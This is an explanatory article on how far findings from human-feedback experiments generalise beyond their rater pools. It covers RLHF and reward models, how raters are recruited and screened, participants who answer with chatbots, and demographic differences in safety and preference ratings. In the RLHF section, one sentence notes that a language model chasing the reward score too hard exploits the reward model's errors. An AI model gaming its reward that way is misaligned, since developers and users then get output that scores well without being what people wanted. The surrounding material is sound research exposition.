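# How far findings from human-feedback experiments generalise beyond their participant pools

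## Human-feedback experiments and what it means for a result to generalise

A human-feedback experiment is a study in which people known as raters (or annotators or labellers) judge the output of an AI system. Developers use such judgements to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers use them to test whether a method of training or supervision works. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies on these judgements.

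Raters come from a participant pool, which is the group of people a study could have recruited, such as the users of one website for paid online tasks. The study's conclusion is usually meant to apply to a different group, called the target population. For example, a company may pay forty contractors to compare chatbot answers because it wants to know what its customers will find useful. A laboratory may recruit students to judge an argument between two AI systems because it wants to know whether people could supervise a more capable system in the same way.

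### Preference studies and oversight studies

The basic unit of a preference study is the comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then marks the one they prefer. Some studies ask for scores, comments or corrections instead, but comparisons are the usual training data. One reason, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves. Researchers also use comparisons to rank finished models, as on the public leaderboard Arena, where visitors choose between two responses. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback. Almost all of those that used feedback to steer large language models drew on crowdworkers, people who do small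 paid tasks online, and at least 13 relied on their own authors for part of the work.

In an oversight study, participants judge whether an AI's answer is right on a question they would struggle to settle alone. The researchers typically know the correct answer but withhold it. They give the participants some form of help, such as another AI's criticism of the answer, and count how often the participants judge correctly. Researchers run these studies to advance scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

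Debate and consultancy are two designs for human-feedback experiments. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, who picks one. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's errors. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The difference in judges' accuracy between the two designs gives an estimate of how much the opposing AI helps.

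Preference and oversight studies depend on their raters in different ways. An oversight study has an answer key, so a judge can be wrong, and a result from one group may not hold in another because its members know more or read more carefully. A preference study usually has no answer key, so if contractors in one country like long, cheerful answers and customers in another do not, neither group is mistaken, and somebody has to decide whose preferences count.

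### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preference comparisons to train a model. After its initial training, a language model can predict text, but that alone does not make it follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) documented the method in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied it to GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure was as follows.

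1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This data set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked the model's own responses to prompts, between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. This data set held about 33,000 prompts.
3. The developers trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and the difference between two such numbers predicts which response raters would prefer.
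4. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty held the language model close to its starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

When several raters judge the same response, developers must also combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, before training the reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this as a separate step. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it needs the same human judgements.

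Most reward models rest on a formula for paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. Each comparison carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigned to the response the rater chose. The penalty is about 0.1 when P is 90% and about 2.3 when P is 10%.

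Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, choosing it so that the contractors' written demonstrations scored zero on average. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably prefer the response to others, not necessarily that it is good. Lambert notes that raters will choose a response even if every one in the comparison is wrong.

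The formula also has no term for differences between raters. If 70% of judgements favour A, the formula puts A ahead by about 0.85 points, whether every rater leans mildly towards A or the raters form two camps, a larger one that always picks A and a smaller one that always picks B. If there are two camps, a pool with a different mix of them would produce a different gap, but this can't be seen from the fitted scores. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

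By 2026, human comparisons supply only part of the training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources of reward alongside RLHF: automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code because a program can test the answer, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores and combines. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points to recent technical reports that use both in large-scale training. An AI can also replace the human rater and choose between two responses, sometimes guided by written principles. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert puts a single human preference judgement at a dollar or more and an AI judgement at less than a cent. AI has largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of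 human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as work the company still pays people on data platforms to do. People also write principles and supply the correct answers for many tests, so a few human judgements can shape much of the automated scoring.

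### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, settings and measures other than those studied. This definition adapts one from experimental social science, where researchers ask whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes (EGAP, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*).

InstructGPT shows how a result can generalise well in one of these respects and badly in another. Contractors compared the outputs of a model meant for OpenAI's customers. The tasks were overwhelmingly in English, and free-form writing made up almost half of the customer prompts used for the reward model, so the findings bear less directly on, say, legal questions in Hindi. The setting also differed from ordinary use because contractors judged answers to prompts that other people had written. Ouyang and colleagues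 acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the person who wrote a prompt wanted.

How much InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 depended heavily on the measure. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On a test of toxic language, InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. On two tests of social bias, it showed no significant improvement. Treating the 85% as a general measure of better behaviour would therefore overestimate the change in bias.

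No experiment generalises to everything, so anyone claiming external validity must specify what the result should generalise to, which depends on the raters' role. Coyne separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, over how the system should behave. Raters who merely extend the designers' judgement should decide as the designers would, and they need not resemble the public unless the developers present them as its representatives. Coyne finds that published work mixes these roles, generally without distinguishing or defending them.

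External validity differs from reliability, which is whether the same raters would give the same answers again. A rater who sees the same pair twice and prefers A on Monday but B on Friday is unreliable. Reliability also differs from agreement between raters. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but measuring how stable one person's answers are would require repeated judgements by that person.

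Forty raters may each be perfectly consistent and still share tastes that few customers have, so reliable ratings may not represent the target population. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise but low bias, while AI preference data have low noise but high bias. The rule seems sound for noise, which averages out over many judgements. Whether the bias is low depends on how closely the raters resemble the target population, and averaging judgements from one pool cannot show that.

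A study also needs construct validity, which means that the answers measure what they should. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. If raters everywhere gave identical answers to the narrower questions, the result would generalise perfectly but could still miss every harm that the questions leave out. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) treat construct validity and external validity as separate requirements for a causal conclusion.

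### Levels and contrasts

How much the participant pool matters depends heavily on whether a study reports a level or a contrast. A level is an absolute quantity, such as the share of responses that raters call unsafe. A contrast is a difference between two conditions judged by the same kind of people, such as the change in that share when developers adopt a new training method.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters judge the same responses from an old method and a new one. Group A calls 30% of the old method's responses unsafe and 20% of the new method's. Group B, which is stricter, calls 50% of the old method's responses unsafe and 40% of the new method's. The last two rows of the table show the results a study would get from a mixture of the two groups.

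| Raters | Old method | New method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Group B only | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Equal numbers of A and B | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Four from A for each one from B | 34% | 24% | −10 points |

The level depends on the pool, so the old method's unsafe rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on whom the study recruited. If a share *w* of the pool comes from group A and the rest from group B, the level in percent is 30*w* + 50(1 − *w*) under the old method and 20*w* + 40(1 − *w*) under the new one. The contrast between the methods is 10 percentage points for any value of *w*. A researcher who recruited only from group A would therefore still report the right improvement for both groups.

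The change in the overall percentage rated unsafe doesn't depend on the mix of groups in the pool, because both groups see the same improvement. If group B had seen none, the change would be 10*w* points, where *w* is group A's share of the pool, and would depend on the mix just as the overall percentage itself does. Whether real groups see equal improvements is an empirical question. Even here, the improvements are equal only in percentage points. Ten points is a third of what group A called unsafe and a fifth of what group B did, so the relative improvement is larger for group A.

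Some decisions depend on a level, and others only on a contrast between two levels. Suppose a company will release a model only if raters call fewer than 5% of its responses unsafe. This decision depends on a level, and changing the raters could change whether the model passes. Choosing between two training methods depends on a contrast, because the company needs to know which method raters judge safer. The size of the gap is often secondary.

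Levels depend on the choice of test items as well as the choice of people. For their toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues departed from their usual sampling by drawing prompts evenly across the range from mild to highly toxic, to see how the models handled the worst inputs. The share of toxic outputs partly reflects this decision. The decision has less effect on a comparison of two models on the same prompts, though the gap between them could be wider on toxic prompts than on mild ones.

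Ouyang and colleagues also made an early check on whether a contrast would carry over to new people. They hired a second set of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and found that these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. They also divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose judgements had trained them. This is fair evidence that the preference for InstructGPT was not peculiar to the people who trained it. But the second set of contractors came from the same vendors as the first, so the check covered only a similar pool of people. Ouyang and colleagues called it preliminary, and left open how the models would perform with broader groups of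 users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

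## How raters are recruited and screened

Before anyone compares two responses, people join a platform, meet a study's conditions, pass a test and keep participating. Each step changes who is left in the participant pool.

### Filters between the public and the data

Most paid raters belong to an online labour platform. Prolific recruits participants mainly for academic research and had about 200,000 active members, according to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024). Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an older marketplace for small online tasks, Upwork lists freelancers, and firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI supply teams of raters to AI developers. Even a random sample from one of these platforms represents only its members, so it leaves out people who don't want this kind of work or have never heard of the site.

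Researchers then narrow the membership by country, language and track record. For the early Anthropic AI assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues invited only MTurk workers in the United States who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. They had tried the general and international workforce and thought its work considerably worse, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a good education and excellent English among the usual requirements for labellers.

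Such rules probably improve the quality of the work, but they exclude most of the world's population from data that developers may later describe as human preferences. Many studies also require a high approval rating, meaning that clients accepted nearly all of a worker's past tasks. This favours people who are good at giving clients what they want.

Quality checks remove many of the remaining raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from a nominal $41 to $93. The same number of answers from locally recruited students cost $69. Because this kind of task has right answers, researchers can check whether their exclusions improved accuracy. Preference tasks usually have no right answers, so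 developers screen candidates on something else, such as how well they write or how often they agree with the developers.

Some recruits leave partway through. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained an OpenAI model to answer questions by searching the web, and surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks about the job. The vast majority enjoyed the work, as might be expected in a group that excludes everyone who quit early. Researchers also differ in how they count people who leave, and a platform's apparent rate of bad data can depend heavily on that choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* covers a dispute over an MTurk study by Webb and Tangney, who counted people as participants even if they never finished.

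Some individual judgements are also missing from the data. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip prompts that were very unclear or that required expertise they lacked. Lambert notes that developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches they buy from vendors. The finished data therefore probably contain too few specialised questions and badly worded requests, although real users send many of both.

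### Three documented pools

Some of the fullest public accounts of raters come from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022.

| | WebGPT | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 56 contractors | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger MTurk group |
| Source | Upwork, Surge AI | Upwork, Scale AI | MTurk, Upwork |
| Basis of selection | Paid trial with checked work | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive prompts | Sophistication and variety of their conversations |
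| Agreement with researchers | 74% | Soft cutoff of 75% for selection | About 63% |

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. They also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive topics for. They used their own judgement to make the final selection.

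Only 19 of these contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or roughly four, four and three people. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' documents, misreports these data by placing 53% of the contractors in South-East Asia. In the original paper, 53% is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

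Two years earlier, OpenAI had used a different team of labellers to train a model that summarises text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar survey of that team. The 21 labellers who answered it were more likely to be White and American than those in the later survey.

Bai and colleagues guessed that workers who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its responses well, so they read samples of the workers' writing instead of screening for agreement. They evaluated only their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. (Separately, MTurk workers as a whole also supplied about 80% of the data.) They chose a list of "select" workers from this group and added recruits from Upwork.

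The select workers tended to be younger than the general MTurk group and were more likely to have a college degree. Of 115 general workers who answered a survey, 39% were 45 or older, compared with 11% of 28 select workers, none of whom was over 54. About 35% of the general workers had no college degree, compared with 18% of the select workers. Selecting workers for their writing may explain part of these differences, but about half of the select workers came from Upwork, so the change of platform may also explain some of them.

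Work was also concentrated in the WebGPT project, where the five busiest contractors supplied about half the data, roughly 10% each, against about 1% for each of the other 51. If one of the five preferred long answers, that preference would have had about ten times the influence of a typical colleague's. A demographic survey counts each person once, so it can show a balanced team even when a few similar people made most of the judgements. Concentration also means the data contain less independent information than the number of comparisons suggests.

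Developers accept relying on a small group of raters for practical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of raters small to make close communication easier. In Anthropic's project, MTurk workers chose to take on more tasks than the Upwork recruits, and payment per task encouraged them to work quickly.

### Selecting raters for agreement

Choosing raters who agree with the researchers raises agreement almost automatically. In a hypothetical screening test of 100 comparisons, 60 have one plainly better response, which every candidate picks. The other 40 depend on taste, with half the candidates preferring brief answers, as the researchers do, and half preferring detailed ones. Candidates who prefer brief answers agree with the researchers on all 100 comparisons, while the others agree on 60. A 75% cutoff therefore admits all the candidates who prefer brief answers and none of the others.

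Before the screening, two candidates picked at random would agree on 80% of the comparisons on average, while two selected raters agree on all of them. A selected rater and a random member of the original group still agree on only 80%, because the screening didn't change anyone's judgments. The perfect agreement within the team shows that its members apply one standard consistently, but not that outsiders share that standard, because the screening removed the people who didn't.

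Low agreement can also come from carelessness, in which case the filter is useful. An agreement score alone doesn't separate careless raters from those who consistently hold another view. Showing all raters some comparisons twice would help tell them apart.

Different tastes and random error probably both contributed to the disagreement in Anthropic's data. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. However, their largest preference model (or reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model was trained on the crowdworkers' choices, so if they had differed from the researchers only in taste, it should have learned those tastes and disagreed just as much. More likely, some of the disagreement was random error, which cancels out over many judgements. This evidence is modest because it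 comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

When Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to receive lower agreement scores, so selecting workers by these scores would have penalised them for their choice of topic.

The InstructGPT results also give little evidence that screening produces high agreement. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the second set of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without the test. This was not a controlled comparison, and the second set may have judged easier pairs. Most comparisons in the training data were rated by only one contractor, so there is no way to tell whether another would have disagreed with those ratings.

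### Contractors, crowd participants, volunteers, experts and users

Contractors like OpenAI's resemble temporary staff. They read long instructions and ask researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their judgements probably move towards the researchers' own. This is useful if the raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, but a drawback if they are meant to represent the public. Participants on Prolific usually spend minutes on a study rather than months. Researchers can recruit many more of them and record their backgrounds, but have little time to teach them a complicated task.

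Visitors to a public leaderboard such as Arena recruit themselves. They write their own prompts, so unlike contractors they know what they wanted from the response. But they aren't a sample of any defined population, and people who enjoy testing chatbots probably cast a disproportionate share of the votes.

A company that wants to satisfy its customers can collect ratings from ordinary users of its product. Lambert describes applications that occasionally show users two responses, or let them mark a single response with a thumbs up or down. The resulting data cover only users who choose to click, and the customer base can itself be unusual. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards their networks.

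Domain experts can catch errors that other raters would miss, and developers have to book vendors' work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead, according to Lambert. Experts are less suitable as stand-ins for laypeople. An explanation that is clear to a physicist may baffle a school pupil, so findings about which answers experts prefer may not hold for the people who ask the questions.

### Participants who answer with AI

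Participants who pass every filter may still use a chatbot to write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, requiring US residence and an approval rating above 98% on both. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

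Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk for suspected AI use. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Neither figure is exact, because the researchers had no independent record of who had used AI. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. In a separate group of 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI, there were no suspected cases, but the difference between four and none is too small to attribute to the request.

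Other estimates are higher, partly because they measure different things. Xu and Malkin's *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier work in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions. People who report having done this may not do it in any given survey. The paper also cites *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), in which up to 45% of participants were seen copying or pasting text. That is an upper bound on AI use, since people copy text for many reasons.

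Fully automated participants seem much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than those of modern chatbots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance.

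Prolific funded this study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out. In a trial, the company's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify the results, because Prolific has not released the tool. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the rate could be higher in a less selective sample.

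AI-written survey answers are much harder to detect from the text alone when the AI imitates a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, scored detectors by how often they rated a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, where 50% is chance. The best existing detectors reached 79–93% on answers that an AI had written from the question alone. Most were close to chance on AI agents that copied a real respondent's style across a whole survey. The researchers' own method, which looks at patterns such as unusually even answer lengths, caught 27.7% of these agents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of humans. In a survey of 1,000 participants that included 100 such agents, it would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 45 humans.

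These studies looked at surveys with written answers, so the rates they found may not apply to preference comparisons. A rater can answer a comparison with a single click, leaving no text for a detector to examine. Logging copying would catch a rater who pasted both responses into a chatbot, but not one who photographed the screen. Undetected chatbot use would turn supposedly human preference data into AI feedback.

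Raters' use of AI could also distort selection for agreement. Xu and Malkin found that the written answers of suspected AI users were more alike in meaning than other participants' answers. If the same is true of comparisons, raters who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other unusually often and look reliable. Ordinary comprehension checks offer some protection for now. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed one, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading.

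### What laboratories disclose

Public information about raters has become scarcer since the InstructGPT paper. *Decoding Alignment* examines how developers hired, selected and prepared the annotators for six families of models, using documents published up to August 2025. It finds detailed information from OpenAI for InstructGPT, but nothing further for GPT-4 or its successors, including GPT-5. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists the kinds of work that the company pays people on data platforms to do, but the list doesn't show how many people did the work, where they live or how the company chose them.

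*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Its criteria include the sources of newly commissioned human data and the instructions given to the people who produce it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least transparent topics. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly assessed companies, but scores also fell at companies assessed the year before, including OpenAI (by 14 points), Google (by 6) and Anthropic (by 5). IBM scored 95, so at least one commercial developer can disclose extensively.

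Open-weight models are little better documented. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent public datasets of this kind are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. One obstacle is that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. For information on how such a workforce might be chosen, outsiders still have to rely largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022.

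## How far judgements differ between groups of raters

The make-up of a participant pool matters only if different kinds of people judge AI outputs differently. Researchers who compare groups' average judgements often find differences, especially by age and country. But knowing a person's demographics usually does little to improve predictions of that person's judgements. Both findings can be true because two groups can have different averages even when judgements vary much more within each group than between them.

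Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Where they live | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US and UK | Which of two chatbots was better |
| PRISM | About 1,500 | 38 countries | How good a chatbot's responses were, often on values or controversies |
| DICES | 123 for each of 350 conversations, plus a larger set of conversations with other raters | US and India | Whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe |
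| D3code | 4,309 | 21 countries | How offensive online comments were |

HUMAINE and PRISM mainly show whether groups rank chatbots in the same order, while DICES and D3code mainly show whether some groups call more material unsafe or offensive than others do.

### Chatbot rankings by age, politics and region

HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is the largest of these studies. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots side by side. After at least three turns, they said which chatbot was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models and 22 strata, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

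The researchers fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model that gives each chatbot a general score and adjusts it for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. The overall ranking weights these groups by their census shares. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance between a chatbot's rank within a group and its overall rank. This was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity.

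Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among US participants aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older participants in both countries.

The InstructGPT contractors and Anthropic's select workers who answered surveys were mostly young. If HUMAINE's finding about age is correct, those pools lacked many of the people most likely to disagree with them.

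All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and benefits if customers believe that the choice of participants matters. This is a reason to check the result, which others can do with the published data. The main thing to check is how much of the shift is sampling noise, since Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the average shifts and don't report how large a shift chance alone would produce.

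A rough calculation suggests that some of the difference between groups is noise. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If these were spread evenly over 28 chatbots, each chatbot would appear in about 130 to 190 of them, and its win rate would have a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Even in the full data, the researchers could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked chatbots. If neighbouring chatbots are about a point apart, errors of this size could move one several places even if every group had identical tastes.

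Noise probably doesn't explain the whole age effect. The strata were of similar size, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. Even if the entire 1.3-place shift for ethnicity were noise, the 2.8-place shift for age would be more than twice as large. This comparison is imperfect because the statistical model moves each group's results towards the overall average, but moves them less where the estimated variation is larger, which leaves in more noise. The age differences are probably real but smaller than 2.8 places. Repeating the analysis many times with randomly shuffled age labels would show how much smaller.

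Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the chatbots on different questions. Even a real difference between the age groups' judgements could therefore come from those questions rather than from different tastes.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) partly to study how judgements differ across many countries. They recruited about 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples of 300 in the UK and 300 in the US. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a topic that divides people in their community.

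The rankings varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the US. Chance could explain a good part of these shifts, because random samples of 100 participants were noisy enough to make the order of the top ten models uncertain. The census-matched samples account for 600 participants, which leaves about 900 for the rest of the world, so some regional rankings are probably based on little more than 100 people.

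Participants from different groups raised somewhat different topics. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But the groups' topics overlapped heavily, and people who asked nearly the same question still disagreed about the answers. The US participants also disagreed among themselves. Their most popular model won only 45% of its contests against up to three others.

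*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later to test how much developers would gain by catering to individual tastes. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which and rated them from 0 to 100. The first was a generic Llama model. The second was the same model trained on the pooled PRISM ratings, and the third was also trained to adapt to each participant's own past ratings. The fourth had no extra training but was given a written description of the participant.

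Pooled training raised the average rating by 4.33 points over the generic model, and individual training raised it by 5.78. Adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points, a third of the gain from learning what participants liked in general. This suggests that a diverse group of raters shares many preferences about chatbot responses. The remaining differences could still be large, because the method had only about 50 ratings per person to learn from and may have captured individual tastes poorly.

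Telling the chatbot about a participant's demographics didn't help. Chatbots given only this information scored 52 on average, compared with 65 for the individually trained model. Much of the gap seems to come from the prompted chatbots' shorter answers, so the result is stronger evidence about this way of using demographics than about whether groups differ.

### Safety and offensiveness

Most safety datasets keep only the majority verdict from a few ratings per item, which hides disagreement. DICES (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) and D3code (Davani and colleagues, 2024) keep every rating and record who gave it.

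The best evidence on culture comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They found only eight safety datasets that record raters' country as well as their demographics, including PRISM, D3code and the larger part of DICES. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey.

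Their analysis starts with a model in which each rating depends on how severe the item is, how strict the rater is in general, and random error:

rating = average + rater's strictness + item's severity + error

They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model, and measured how much this reduced the unexplained differences in strictness. They did the same with cultural zones. Demographics and cultural zones each significantly improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets. Zones still improved predictions when the model already included demographics, so the differences between countries don't merely reflect, say, younger raters in some of them.

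The researchers estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive. Developers who ignored culture when labelling these items would probably classify them as safe, even though raters with a particular combination of cultural values consider them unsafe. A developer could have a good average safety score and still miss these items.

Some of the underlying datasets are weaker evidence about group differences than their number of ratings suggests. The larger part of DICES contains over 50,000 ratings, but Saakyan and colleagues count only 119 raters in it, and *SimBench* (2025) reports 173. A comparison between the US and India therefore uses roughly 60 to 90 people per country. In PRISM, each participant rated only their own conversations, so the data can't show how another group would have judged the same response.

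Other studies find differences within countries. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which raters' gender, age and ethnicity help predict how safe they consider AI-generated images. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that men rated chatbot responses 18% less toxic than women did, Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

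The differences between groups are smaller than those percentages suggest. The percentages come from a type of statistical model that estimates odds, so they presumably describe changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. If half of White participants rated a response above a certain point on the sensitivity scale, odds 58% higher would put the figure for Black participants at about 61%. The 18% reduction for men would lower a figure of 50% to about 45%. These differences are still meaningful, but the groups overlap a great deal.

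### How little demographics predict about individuals

Saakyan and colleagues found that accounting for demographics reduced the variance in raters' strictness by 5.25% on average, and accounting for cultural zones reduced it by 5.08%. The reduction for demographics would lower a standard deviation of 1 to about 0.97. Two raters of the same age, gender and ethnicity would therefore differ in strictness almost as much as two raters picked at random.

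Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about each item a single characteristic, such as age or country, could explain. It was at most 6.2% in D3code, 1.7% in DICES and 2.6% in POPQUORN, a third dataset that includes ratings of offensive comments. Pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and belonging to the same demographic group changed the rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

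Some reported group differences may be weaker than they first appeared. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed D3code, POPQUORN and two other English-language datasets with a model that accounts for how strict or lenient each rater generally is. They tested thousands of possible effects and kept only the clear ones. In POPQUORN, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own, although earlier researchers had found demographic differences there.

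The likely reason is that the earlier analysis didn't include a term for each rater. POPQUORN has 262 raters who gave about 50 ratings each. If one older rater is unusually strict, an analysis that treats the ratings as independent counts this as if 50 older people had each given a strict rating. Once the model includes each rater's strictness, the evidence for an age difference weakens. But Maurer and colleagues' method is deliberately conservative, so an effect it didn't detect could still be real but small.

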